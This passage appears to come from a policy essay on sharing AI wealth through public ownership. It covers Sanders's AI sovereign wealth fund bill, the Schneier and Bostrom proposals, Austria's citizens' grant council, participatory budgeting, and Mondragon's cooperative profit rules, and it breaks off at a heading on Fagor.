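Sanders introduced a far larger plan, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (U.S. Senate bill S. 4825), on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, on companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from large AI models, AI data centres, the chips and equipment that run them, or advanced robotics. Each would issue enough new shares for the Treasury to own exactly half of the company.

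The Treasury would put the shares into a fund, and a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote them and place as many directors as it could on each company's board. The president would appoint the commissioners to five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, and could dismiss them only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. They couldn't own AI shares, and couldn't work for an AI company for five years after leaving the commission.

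The bill is less reassuring than the announcement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, which describes the president as choosing from "bipartisan names provided by Congress". The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for four seats and the speaker of the House the lists for the other three. They would have to consult the other party's senior committee members about five of the seven seats, but one party could write every list whenever it controlled both chambers. No party could hold more than four seats.

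Congress, not the commission, would set the payout. The bill authorises it to spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, on direct payments or on health care, education, housing and the environment. In American budget law an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to pass a further law to release the money. The dividend would therefore depend on each year's budget negotiations, as Alaska's has since 2017. Sanders's office nevertheless says the bill's spending provision would "guarantee" that AI's economic benefits improve everyone's life. The US Constitution would also not protect the fund's principal, so a later Congress could vote to sell the shares and spend everything.

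The bill would affect control of OpenAI as well as its finances. The government would receive half of every class of share, apparently including the Class N shares that let the Foundation alone appoint the company's directors. The bill would also bar AI companies from sharing directors with other kinds of organisation. The nine people who sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company would presumably have to leave one of them, a stricter separation than either attorney general required.

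The bill would make it harder for companies to raise money, because whenever a company sold new shares, it would have to give the government an equal number for free. An investor buying 2% of OpenAI would pay less, knowing that the government's matching shares would dilute every shareholder. That would be a serious problem for companies that spend as much on computers as these do, though it might appeal to people who want AI development to slow down.

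The bill had one sponsor and had gone no further than the Senate Finance Committee by mid-August, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

### How large the payments would be

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The payment figure is correct if the valuation is, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million residents.

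Counting fewer companies gives a smaller payment. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* puts the combined value of Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.7 trillion. Half of that is $3.85 trillion, and 5% of that half is about $193 billion a year, or roughly $570 per resident. The gap is largely because the bill also covers chipmakers and data centre companies. Even $570 may be too high for these four, since the bill would make Alphabet and Meta split off their other businesses and would tax only their AI businesses.

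The table compares these plans with Alaska's fund and the OpenAI Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025. The last column shows what each person would get if the owner paid out 5% a year entirely in cash.

| Fund or stake | Value | People it is meant for | Value per person | 5% a year per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska Permanent Fund | $86 billion | 740,000 | $116,000 | $5,800 |
| Sanders bill, his estimate | $7 trillion | 340 million | $20,600 | $1,030 |
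| Sanders bill, four companies | $3.85 trillion | 340 million | $11,300 | $570 |
| 5% of six companies | $800 billion | 340 million | $2,350 | $120 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $62.5 billion | 340 million | $180 | $9 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | 8.2 billion | $20 | $1 |

Alaska can afford its dividend because it has a lot of oil and few people. The United States would need a fund of about $39 trillion to hold as much per person as Alaska's Permanent Fund does.

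The Foundation could pay its $20 a person only once, whereas the Sanders fund, counting only the four companies, could pay each American 28 times as much every year. Most of that gap arises because fewer people would share the Sanders fund. If the fund's $193 billion a year went to everyone on Earth, each person would get about $23 a year.

Finding the cash is another problem. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. The companies would have to pay the same dividend on the half of their shares that the fund doesn't own, so for the fund to receive $193 billion, the four companies would have to distribute $385 billion. OpenAI is still losing billions of dollars a quarter. The commission could sell some shares anyway, but each sale would reduce the public's votes. Sanders's office says that if share prices fell,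 the companies would bear the losses, not the government. Taxpayers wouldn't have paid for the shares, but the yearly payment would still shrink, perhaps just when people had come to rely on it.

### A regulator that owns shares

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, warns that a government with a stake in an AI company "may think twice before intervening aggressively" against it on issues such as safety and competition. Brad Stone, the editor of Bloomberg Businessweek, suspects that this reluctance may be one reason AI executives have volunteered their stock. Blueprint for Free Speech quotes both. If a safety rule cut the four companies' value by 10%, a government holding half of them would lose $385 billion on paper, and each American's annual cheque would be $57 smaller.

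*OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* shares the worry but gives two counterexamples. Britain earns a lot from fossil fuel taxes but has still promoted electric cars, and governments that tax cigarettes also restrict them. Neither case is quite the same as owning shares, because a cigarette tax discourages smoking, while a shareholder gains when people smoke more. China is a closer comparison because its government owns the national cigarette monopoly. The same officials run and regulate the company, and the country has been slow to restrict smoking in public places.

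The blog post also cites Intel, which the administration has supported since buying its stake. In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. But he praised him after they met, before the government owned any shares, so the stake can't explain the whole change.

The federal government already has a financial interest in AI companies' success because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. A 5% stake would add to that interest. A 50% stake would add far more, and it would also change the politics, because millions of voters would see their payments fall after a new safety rule and might punish the politicians who passed it.

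Alaska's fund has largely avoided this problem by diversifying. It invests the money it receives from oil companies in shares, bonds and property around the world, so a rule that hurts oil producers reduces new deposits but leaves most of the dividend intact. An AI fund could do the same by selling its AI shares and buying a broad mix of assets. The fund would then have no votes in AI companies, and it would miss most of the gain if AI made a few companies enormously rich. OpenAI's suggested fund, which would also invest in businesses that use AI, would be partly diversified.

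Sanders deals with the conflict through the commission's instructions. It would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the companies' solvency, but not to raise the dividend. Its directors could put these aims ahead of profit without fear of being sued. These rules would reduce the conflict for the people who vote the shares, but not for members of Congress, who would be responsible for both the safety laws and the dividend payments.

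The American Action Forum, a think tank, points out that government directors with the same goals would sit on the boards of rival companies, which American competition law normally prohibits to prevent collusion. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate how competitors behave, but it would be hard to tell coordination from several directors following the same instructions. Sanders also says the American people must be able to slow AI down, but a commission that used its votes to slow every leading company at once might violate that ban.

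### Most of humanity gets nothing

The bill's opening findings state that AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity" and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but the bill's payments go to the American people. In his executive order of February 2025, Trump asked officials to plan a national wealth fund. The order was more consistent than the bill, since its stated aim was the "sole benefit of American citizens".

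A national fund deals with the boundary problem, the question of who should have a say, by using an existing electorate. Americans can vote out the politicians who run it, which nobody can do to the OpenAI Foundation's directors. But a Kenyan teacher whose writing helped train a model has neither a vote nor a share. By taking half of OpenAI, the bill would also halve the stake that the Foundation holds for people everywhere, including her. At November's valuation, about $137 billion would move from the Foundation to a fund that excludes her.

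The Foundation has also spent most of its own money on Americans so far, but its directors can change that at their next meeting, and its charitable purpose gives them a reason to. Congress could later pass a law to send some of the fund's money abroad, though the history of foreign aid doesn't suggest it would send much.

### Nationalising the companies

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders think that a public shareholding would make governments serve AI companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026, they propose a different kind of public ownership, in which the government would take over the two companies if investors lost faith in them.

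Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. National laboratories supervised by Congress would develop the models. The data centres would become utilities with local or regional owners and regulated prices, like public water companies. Staff would earn civil service salaries, and executives and investors would get no generous terms. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, and that Congress manages about $200 billion of research spending.

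This plan would produce no profits to distribute. The public would benefit from cheap, open models that serve users instead of advertisers, so Congress wouldn't need to choose between sending people cheques and funding services such as clinics. Without a dividend to protect, Congress might also regulate more freely. But the government would still supervise its own product, and officials who had spent billions on a model might be as reluctant as any investor to withdraw it. Everyone outside the United States would depend on American politicians for access.

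The plan also depends on the companies' value collapsing. Nationalising OpenAI and compensating its owners at a valuation of $1.25 trillion would cost the government more than six years of that research budget. Three months after the article came out, investors were still buying shares at that valuation.

### Shares open to the whole world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom objects to nationalisation because Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American national project would leave the other 95.8% with no ownership and no vote. He would instead let people, pension funds and governments in any country, including governments that the United States regards as rivals, buy shares in the leading AI companies. The host government would still regulate safety, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies,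 tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell.

Bostrom compares the fairness of the two systems using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. If a fraction *p* of the population owns all of something in equal shares, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so the coefficient for an American national project is about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. Open investment is therefore slightly more equal across the world, even though the richest 1% own almost half of all wealth.

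The comparison is useful against people who assume that government ownership must be fairer, but it is a weaker defence of open investment, because 0.9 is still extremely unequal. A garment worker in Bangladesh with no savings would get nothing from an American fund or from a right to buy shares. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for them and let them decide democratically how to vote.

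Those organisations would have to find the money to buy shares, and at November's price 1% of OpenAI would cost $12.5 billion. A buyer who pays the full market price profits only if the company does better than other investors expect. The Sanders bill could reduce inequality among Americans because it gives people shares for free. But it relies on the kind of seizure that Bostrom wants governments to renounce, so a country couldn't adopt both plans. Bostrom's plan would still allow ordinary taxes on profits, and he hopes that charities serving all of humanity will hold a significant part of the shares. The OpenAI Foundation already fits that description.

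### Paying contributors and pricing the models

RadicalxChange, an organisation that designs new forms of ownership and voting, agrees that the public should own part of AI but worries about how this would be done. Participants at a meeting it held feared that a national fund would invite capture, that a national dividend didn't suit something the whole world had helped to build, and that people who earn money from owning AI might stop objecting to how companies use it. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) also rejects handing shares to individuals, citing Russia's experience with vouchers, and proposes two other designs.

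Under "data equity", the people whose work trains a model would own part of it. An internal Anthropic memo from 2021, made public through a lawsuit, had suggested something similar. Individual writers and photographers have no bargaining power against a large company, so RadicalxChange wants an exemption from competition law that would let them negotiate in groups, as American farmers have since 1922. Developers know how much of each kind of data they use and how much additional data improves a model, which would be enough to divide payments roughly among groups. A novelist in Lagos could in principle own a share, but people who had never published anything would get nothing, however much AI changed their lives.

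The other design, "partial common ownership", covers society as a whole. A company would declare a price for its most advanced model and pay a yearly fee based on that price to a public fund. It would also have to sell the model at that price if the government or another approved buyer wanted it. With a hypothetical 3% fee, a company that declared $200 billion would pay $6 billion a year. If it declared $50 billion, it would pay only $1.5 billion, but the government could buy the model at that lower price. Taiwan used a similar rule for land between 1954 and 1977, with the state as the only possible buyer.

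The threat works only if the government has the money and the will to buy. In one version, a public trust would keep the model permanently and license approved companies to operate it on the same terms. RadicalxChange acknowledges that the company willing to pay most for a licence might be the one that exploits the model most aggressively, which may be what the public wants to prevent. Elected bodies would therefore have to decide which uses to allow before bidding began. They would also have to decide how the fund spends the fees, which RadicalxChange leaves open.

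## Austria's citizens' council and other experiments in public grantmaking

Elected politicians control public wealth funds, and most residents influence the funds only at elections. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let 50 residents of Austria, chosen by lot, decide directly how to give away €25 million. The group was called the Guter Rat für Rückverteilung, which means roughly "good council for redistribution". Its decisions were binding, whereas OpenAI's advisers could only make recommendations in 2025.

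Engelhorn comes from the family that founded the chemical company BASF. Austria has no inheritance tax, and she thinks it should have one. "If politics fails, then the citizens have to deal with it themselves," she said in January 2024, according to EMEA Tribune's *Austrian group finalises 25 million euro giveaway of heiress’s money*. She paid for the meetings separately, so the whole €25 million was available for grants.

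### Drawing the 50 members

The Viennese research institute FORESIGHT chose the members in two stages (Haselmayer 2024, *Auswahl der Mitglieder des Guten Rats*). The organisers first wrote to 10,000 people picked at random from the national register of residents. Anyone aged 16 or over whose main home was in Austria, including foreigners, could receive a letter. FORESIGHT had expected about 5% to register their interest, but 1,424 people, or 14%, did.

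Graduates were about six times as likely to register as people with only compulsory schooling. If FORESIGHT had simply drawn 50 names from the volunteers, the council would have had about 18 graduates, rather than the eight needed to match Austria's population, and four or five people with only compulsory schooling, rather than twelve.

In the second stage, FORESIGHT therefore used an algorithm that picks people at random while matching the group to the population. The algorithm balanced the council by gender, age, education, employment, region, type of area, country of birth, income, and opinion on whether wealth in Austria is fairly distributed. The council had nine graduates and ten people with only compulsory schooling. Twelve members thought the distribution of wealth was fair and 38 thought it unfair, the same split as in the population.

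An algorithm can correct only for what the organisers measure. A person with little schooling who volunteers to spend six weekends discussing the distribution of wealth may be quite unlike a neighbour who threw the letter away. *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung* (Haselmayer and Schindler, 2024) reports that in a survey just before the first meeting, 97% of the members who answered the question supported some form of wealth tax. Wealth taxes are also popular with the Austrian public, but not to that degree.

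The invitation may have contributed to this. According to its text, the richest 1% owned about half of the country's wealth, and decisions about large fortunes needed to be democratic. It also included the opposing view, that the rich have worked hard for their money, but someone who held that view could easily have concluded that the council was not meant for them.

Members received €1,200 per weekend, compared with €100 at Austria's earlier citizens' council on climate policy. The organisers also paid for travel, hotels, childcare and interpreters. Of the members surveyed, 43% said the payment had been an important reason to take part. One woman told interviewers she had mainly looked forward to free trips to Salzburg and became interested in the subject only once she was there. Several others had at first suspected a scam.

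### Six weekends in Salzburg

The council met from March to June 2024. Experts gave talks for most of the first two weekends, on subjects such as how wealth is distributed and taxed in Austria. Members then joined groups that each covered one field. These groups researched possible recipients, proposed grants and negotiated the amounts.

Engelhorn had moved the money into a trust account before the first meeting, so she couldn't take it back if she disliked the council's choices. She set only a few limits. The council could not fund unconstitutional or inhumane causes, profit-making projects or political parties. One member had joined hoping to found a party, and learned at the first meeting that the money couldn't be used for that.

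The organisers said at the launch that a decision would need broad support, and that the money would go back to Engelhorn if the members could not agree. This gave members a strong reason to compromise. It also meant that a determined minority could have put all the grants at risk, although nobody seems to have tried.

The organisers' choice of experts could influence members more than Engelhorn's formal limits could. About 90% of the members surveyed found the talks balanced, but around 40% at least partly wanted to hear from different experts. Members' views also moved closer together. Among those who answered both surveys, support for a wealth tax starting at €1 million rose from 51% to 86%, as some members raised their preferred threshold and others lowered it. Haselmayer and Schindler asked the organisers and experts where the €1 million figure had come from, and nobody could explain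 it.

The members may have converged because they had learned something. But the argument for having many people decide depends on them making different mistakes, and people who have heard the same talks and spent six weekends together are more likely to make the same ones.

### The grants

In June the council announced that 77 organisations would share the money. Their fields included the environment, education, integration, health, social issues and poverty, according to Gulf News' *Who will receive the 25 million euros inherited by Austrian heiress*. The grants, paid over a couple of years, ranged from €40,000 to €1.6 million and averaged about €325,000.

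The largest grant went to Naturschutzbund, a nature conservation charity. The Momentum Institute, a left-leaning think tank that argues for wealth taxes, received about €1.2 million. The council was recruited to discuss unequal wealth, and a sceptic could fairly say that it funded campaigners who shared its founder's views. A conservative donor's council might have attracted different volunteers and made different grants, even with the same algorithm.

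None of Engelhorn's limits prevented the members from sending the money abroad. Fundraising-Magazin's *Macht was draus!* (2024) describes all the recipients as Austrian, though it counts 80 projects rather than 77 organisations. GiveWell estimates that its most effective malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, the council's $26.8 million could have saved more than 5,000 lives.

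This supports the prediction that a national public will neglect foreigners, though the test was not entirely fair, because the organisers had asked members to discuss the distribution of wealth in Austria and nobody had told them the money belonged to humanity. A typical Austrian foundation would probably have spent most of it in Austria too. Still, a national panel spending money meant for the whole world will probably need a rule about where to spend it.

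Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of what the 77 grants achieved. The council's process is much better documented than its results, so we can't tell from it whether ordinary people choose better or worse grants than professionals do.

### What the members thought of it

Of the 39 members who completed the final survey, 37 called the council a good or very good thing. Haselmayer and Schindler were working for the council, and the 11 people who didn't answer may have been less happy with it. Even if all 11 disliked it, 74% of the full council would still have approved.

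Members praised the respectful atmosphere, and nearly six in ten said they had at least partly changed their minds during the discussions. One woman with imperfect German said she did not feel ashamed to put on headphones and listen to an interpreter. But about a fifth thought some members had too much influence, and more specific complaints emerged in interviews held in the second half of the process.

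According to one member, people became harsher as the discussion turned to actual sums. Some offered to support another member's proposal in return for a vote for their own. Such deals can be useful because they let two minorities each fund something they care about, but they can also push through two weak projects that most of the council would have rejected.

Another member described a group in which a dominant man proposed organisations that had little to do with the group's subject. The others were tired by then and approved them without checking. A second person from the same group remembered careful research and no dominant members. In another group, two people insisted on a project that the rest disliked. A facilitator got them to talk first about what upset them and then about the facts, and the group settled on a much smaller grant.

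The workload may explain some of these problems. Talks took up most of the first two weekends, which left members about four weekends to find, check and agree on 77 recipients. On average, each member was responsible for half a million euros. A professional programme officer would normally have months to examine grants of that size, and could call the applicants' previous funders.

Taking part also seems to have changed the members. The share active in a party, association or campaign group rose from 8% to 32%, and the share dissatisfied with Austrian democracy rose from 16% to 29% over the same months. Haselmayer and Schindler had no comparison group, so they can't tell how much of either change the council caused.

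### Participatory budgeting in Brazil

Brazilian cities have let the public make spending decisions on a far larger scale. Porto Alegre, a city of more than a million people, started doing this in 1989. Residents met each year in their neighbourhoods to elect delegates and rank what they needed, such as drains, paved streets or clinics. The delegates worked with city officials to turn these rankings into a list of projects. A formula gave more money to districts that were poor or lacked basic services, and the mayor put the result into the budget.

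Hundreds of Brazilian cities adopted some version of participatory budgeting, which allowed economists to compare them with cities that did not. In *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality in Brazil* (2014), Sónia Gonçalves followed cities from 1990 to 2004. Those that adopted it raised the share of their budgets spent on health and sanitation by two to three percentage points, an increase of 20% to 30%, without noticeably raising total spending. Their infant mortality also fell more than in comparable cities, by an extra one to two deaths per 1,000 births, or 5% to 10% of the 1990 rate.

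Michael Touchton and Brian Wampler found a larger effect in *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions* (2014). In Brazil's larger cities, infant mortality was nearly 20% lower where participatory budgeting had lasted more than eight years.

These cities were not randomly assigned to use participatory budgeting. Many had mayors from the left-wing Workers' Party, who may have improved clinics in other ways at the same time. Both studies use methods meant to account for this, including following the same cities over time, but these methods can't rule out the mayors' influence. An earlier study by Carew Boulding and Wampler, *Voice, Votes, and Resources* (2010), found slightly higher spending on health and education but little sign that people were better off because of it. The evidence for a shift in spending is therefore stronger than the evidence for lives saved.

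If the effect is real, the most likely reason is that residents knew things officials didn't know or had ignored. A resident whose street floods with sewage doesn't need an expert to know that it needs a drain. A panel deciding on malaria research or crop forecasts for strangers would lack that advantage. Brazilian residents were also choosing for themselves, and they could see by the next year whether anyone had built the drain.

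Participatory budgeting has also depended on the politicians who allow it. Porto Alegre's programme weakened after the Workers' Party lost the mayor's office in 2004, and the city suspended it in 2017. A foundation's board could similarly abandon a citizens' panel unless the board had given up the legal power to do so.

### Participatory grantmaking

Some foundations already practise participatory grantmaking, in which the people the grants are meant to serve help make, or make outright, the decision about who receives them. At FRIDA, a fund for young feminist groups in poorer countries, applicants in each region vote on one another's proposals. Other funds use panels of local residents, disabled people or former grantees.

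Evidence on how well public grantmaking works is limited. *Deciding Together* (2018), a widely used guide by Cynthia Gibson and Jen Bokoff, relies mainly on practitioners' accounts of their own programmes. These practitioners generally report that the method builds trust and reaches groups that staff would have missed, but takes more time. They have little to compare their grants with, because funds rarely have staff and a panel choose separately from the same applications.

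Who turns up depends a good deal on what is at stake. Porto Alegre's meetings attracted many poor residents because poor districts had the most to gain. The Austrian letters went to everyone equally, and well-off graduates were the most likely to reply. A fund that relies on an open call, without a second draw to balance the volunteers, should expect to attract activists, educated people and friends of the applicants. That may not matter when a disability fund wants experienced disabled activists on its panel, but it matters a lot if the panel claims to represent the public.

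The cost of running a panel per dollar given away depends mainly on the size of the fund. If recruiting, paying and supporting a panel costs $50,000 (an invented figure), that would be half of a $100,000 fund but 5% of a $1 million fund. The Guter Rat paid its members up to €360,000, or 1.4% of the money they gave away. Staff, experts, interpreters, hotels and films would have added to that.

The best evidence on whether the public chooses differently from its representatives comes from two experiments with village projects. In one, described in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose projects either by a vote of all residents or at meetings of village representatives. Voting had little effect on which projects villages chose, but it made people much more satisfied with the outcome. This suggests that public votes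 can make decisions more legitimate in people's eyes, but it gives little reason to expect better projects.

Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov ran a similar experiment in 250 Afghan villages, described in *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (2017). Village leaders' preferences influenced the choice of projects at consultation meetings, but not when residents voted by secret ballot. The Austrian group with the dominant member might also have benefited from a secret ballot.

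### Drawing a panel from the whole world

No worldwide register of residents exists, so the Austrian method can't simply be scaled up. The Global Assembly, a citizens' assembly on climate change held in 2021, selected locations by lottery instead. Its organisers used a NASA database of population density to pick 100 points on the globe, with crowded places more likely to be chosen, as Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* explains. They then looked for a community organisation near each point.

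These local hosts knocked on doors and stopped people in the street to find possible members. From this pool, the organisers chose 100 people, balancing them by age, gender, education and views on climate change, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). They planned for 60 members from Asia and 17 from Africa. Before the draw, e-mc2.gr's *Global citizens’ assembly to be chosen for UN climate talks* reported that about 70 members would be living on $10 a day or less.

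The 100 members spent 68 hours together online over 11 weeks. They received a stipend, technical help and translation, and 98 of them stayed until the end. According to the Global Assembly organisers, more than 50 people supported the sessions, in addition to the local hosts. That much labour makes a global panel expensive even without flights or hotels.

A host who recruits by knocking on doors can avoid a dangerous street or favour people who seem cooperative, so residents do not have the equal chance of selection that Austrians on the register had. In some countries, an organisation may be unable to recruit freely, or members may be afraid to speak openly.

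A hundred people are also very few to represent the world. Each member stood for about 79 million people, so a country the size of Austria had only about a one in nine chance of having a member. With the 1,000 points that the organisers hope to use in future, its chance would be about two in three.

The organisers also kept control of the agenda. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*, a committee of experts chose the question, how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way", and prepared the information booklet. The members had no power to implement their answer. They presented proposals at the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021, when they were about halfway through their work, and finished in December, after the conference had ended.

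*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (2023), an evaluation by Nicole Curato and colleagues, reports that the organisers aimed to set a precedent for bringing ordinary people's voices into international negotiations. No government had promised to listen to the assembly. A foundation could avoid that problem by giving a panel money to spend, which doesn't require 190 governments to agree. But members who might argue politely over a declaration could argue much harder over $100 million, as some of the Austrians did over €25 million.

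### An illustration: a panel with $100 million

The design below is an illustration, and its prices are invented. Suppose a foundation gives away $1 billion a year, roughly what the OpenAI Foundation planned for 2026, and lets a global panel of 300 people decide how to use $100 million of it. About 54 members are from India and 13 from the United States. The panel meets online for 80 hours over four months and in person for a 40-hour week.

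| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 300 places at $5,000 | $1.5 million |
| Members' pay | 300 people, 120 hours at $25 | $0.9 million |
| Local hosts, devices and internet | $6,000 per member | $1.8 million |
| Facilitators and interpreters | 8 for each of 30 groups, 120 hours at $60 | $1.7 million |
| Travel and lodging | $5,000 per member | $1.5 million |
| Research staff | 20 people at $150,000 | $3.0 million |
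| Audit and evaluation | Fixed sum | $1.5 million |
| **Total** | | **$11.9 million** |

That leaves $88.1 million for grants. An ordinary board would also need the researchers and evaluators, so the panel itself adds $7.4 million in costs. To make up for that expense, the panel's grants would have to do about 8% more good per dollar than the board's. If the panel controlled $500 million at the same cost, the figure would be only 1.5%. People who value a fair procedure for its own sake might accept the extra cost even if the grants were no better.

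The members would first decide how to divide the money between broad aims, and leave the search for good programmes to specialists. Each member would privately divide 100 points among the aims, and the panel would use the median for each aim so that a few extreme answers couldn't shift the result much. Suppose the medians are 35 for preventing child deaths, 25 for schooling, 15 for cash to the poorest households and 5 for protecting farmers from bad weather. These total 80, so the organisers multiply each by 1.25 to bring the total to 100. The four aims would receive $38.5 million, $27.5 million, $16.5 million and $5.5 million.

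Specialists would next propose several programmes for each aim, with costs and evidence. Members could question the specialists, reject programmes and ask for others, then approve the final list by secret ballot. This should suit a large panel better than asking tired members to find 77 recipients themselves.

PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, wants citizens' assemblies on climate to have independent procedures for choosing experts, setting the agenda and voting. It also wants citizens to influence the agenda and to check afterwards what happened to their recommendations. A panel that spends money would need these protections and some stricter ones:

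- The foundation transfers the money to a separate charity before the panel meets. The charity can refuse a grant only if it is illegal or outside the charitable purpose, and must publish its reasons. The panel then decides how to use the refused money.
- The final list needs 60% of the votes. If the panel can't agree, the money waits for the next panel, so the foundation gains nothing from a deadlock.
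- Members choose a third of the experts. They declare any ties to applicants and don't vote on those applications.
- No more than 20% of the money can benefit any one country, which protects countries with few members or none.
- Twenty members have the task of arguing for children and future people at every stage, though they have the same single vote as everyone else.
- A new panel meets each year. Thirty members of the previous one return, without a vote, to report on how the earlier grants turned out.

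By imposing the 20% cap, the foundation would take some power away from the panel. A panel might have good reasons to put half of its money into relieving a famine in one country. The foundation could let a two-thirds majority lift the cap, but the largest national groups might then combine to do so.

Corruption would be a greater danger here than in Austria. For a member who lives on $10 a day, a $10,000 bribe would be almost three years' income, and an applicant hoping for $20 million could afford to bribe many members. Secret ballots help because a briber can't check how anyone voted. The organisers could also keep members' names private until the vote, although this would make it harder for journalists to check whether the draw was honest.

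To test whether the panel chose well, the foundation could give its own staff another $100 million a year to grant under the same purpose, country cap and deadline. Evaluators who did not know who had picked each grant would then compare the results. One year would be too short, because one or two outstanding grants could decide the outcome. After five years, the foundation would have ten sets of grants to compare and could make a much better-informed decision about whether to increase the panel's share of the budget or close the panel down.

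## Mondragon's member votes and the Novo Nordisk Foundation's appointed board

Workers at the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country have voted on how to use the profits since the 1950s. Unlike members of a citizens' panel, who can leave once they have spent the panel's money, they keep working at the cooperatives after they vote. Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the maker of Ozempic, leaves such decisions to an appointed board. Both organizations have handled large companies' profits for decades, so they have a much longer record than any panel of randomly chosen citizens.

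Mondragon is a group of separate businesses, most of them worker cooperatives. They make car parts and machine tools, sell groceries, and run a bank and a university. According to Mondragon's *Annual Report 2025*, the group employed about 71,400 people that year and made a profit of €618.8 million, almost half of it at the bank. Every member of a worker cooperative has one vote at its general assembly, whatever their job. The assembly elects a governing council, which hires the managers. The assembly also decides each year what to do with the surplus, which is roughly the cooperative's profit.

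### Dividing €100 of surplus

The Basque cooperative law, printed in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2020), fixes part of the decision in advance. At least 10% of the available surplus must go to education, the promotion of cooperatives and other public purposes, and at least another 20% must go into a compulsory reserve, which stays in the business. The assembly controls the other 70%. It can save more, give some to employees who aren't members, or credit the money to members in proportion to their work.

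Suppose a cooperative has €100 left after paying tax and making up earlier losses. If the assembly votes to credit €45 to members (an invented figure) and saves the rest, the money is divided like this:

| Use | Who sets the amount | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Education and public purposes | The law, as a minimum | €10 |
| Compulsory reserve | The law, as a minimum | €20 |
| Further reserves | The assembly | €25 |
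| Members' capital accounts | The assembly | €45 |

The €45 stays in the member's capital account, which helps finance the business, and members normally withdraw it only when they leave or retire. The cooperative may then take up to five years to pay. Until it pays, the account can earn interest at a rate capped by law, and the cooperative can deduct losses from it. A 30-year-old who votes for a larger credit may have to wait until her sixties for the money, and will get less if the business does badly. She therefore has a stronger reason to care about the long term than an Alaskan voting on this year's dividend.

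Members receive monthly advances instead of wages, and they could try to avoid the 10% by raising these advances until no surplus remained. But the law lets a cooperative deduct advances from its surplus only up to the normal local pay for that kind of work.

The group also takes a share before the assembly votes. Each cooperative puts at least 13% of its profit into a fund for its division, which helps loss-making cooperatives in that division. Ignoring tax, a cooperative would have to earn about €115 to have €100 left to divide. *Inter-cooperation Mechanisms in Mondragon* (Arando and Arenaza Bengoa, 2018) adds that a fifth of the education money, or €2 of the €10, goes to a group fund for training and research.

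### What members give to outsiders

Only the €10 resembles a charity's grants. The law requires that it go to the public, whatever the members want, and the cooperative's ordinary creditors can't take it. A tenth of Mondragon's 2025 profit would be about €62 million, though taxes, past losses and the bank's own rules would change the actual figure.

The legislature also limits what the money can pay for. When cooperatives wanted to use it for disaster relief, they had to ask politicians to change the law, who did so in December 2024, according to the Basque Government (2025). Members elsewhere might welcome a similar limit, because it stops a majority from spending the money on itself and calling that a public purpose.

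The assembly may give more than the minimum. Cajamar's *Distribution of profit* (2025) gives an example from a Spanish cooperative bank outside the Mondragon group. In May 2025, Cajamar's assembly had €194.1 million to distribute. It put 87% into reserves, gave the required 10% to education and promotion, and then added another €5.7 million, or 2.9%. Members also received €97.6 million in interest on their capital, which was a third of the year's profit and about 17 times the voluntary contribution.

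Members also vote on proposals that others have prepared. *Exploring the relationship between the gender composition of senior company bodies* (Ibarzabal-Zulaika, Arenaza-Bengoa and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 Mondragon cooperatives from 2010 to 2022. Those with more women on the governing council distributed less of their surplus, while those with more women in senior management distributed more. The study can't easily show why, but we would have little reason to expect either pattern if only the assembly mattered.

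### Workers without a vote

Most people who work for Mondragon are probably not members. LagunAro, the fund that provides members with pensions and unemployment cover, had 30,135 active members at the end of 2025, or about 42% of the group's workforce. This comparison is rough because some cooperatives outside the group also use LagunAro. *Cooperative AI?*, a 2025 essay by Scholz and Tortorici on whether cooperatives could build AI, also says that most of the workforce remains outside the cooperative structure.

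Basque law gives some protection to hired staff who are not members. Their total hours may normally be no more than 30% of the members' total, although the law has many exceptions. When the cooperative makes a profit, a non-member must get at least a quarter of the amount it credits to a member in an equivalent job. This share counts as pay, so the non-member gets the money sooner than the member does, but has no vote on the amount.

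These limits apply to the cooperative's own staff. Mondragon's industrial businesses employ 9,708 people at plants outside Spain, more than a third of their workforce, and a cooperative normally owns such plants through ordinary companies. An engineer in the Basque Country can therefore vote on profits that a machinist in China helped to earn, while the machinist can't. An AI cooperative would also be tempted to leave some of its workers out of its membership. If its researchers were members and the people who label its training data worked for a contractor in Nairobi, most of the people doing the work could have no vote, however democratic the cooperative was for its members.

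### The failure of Fagor

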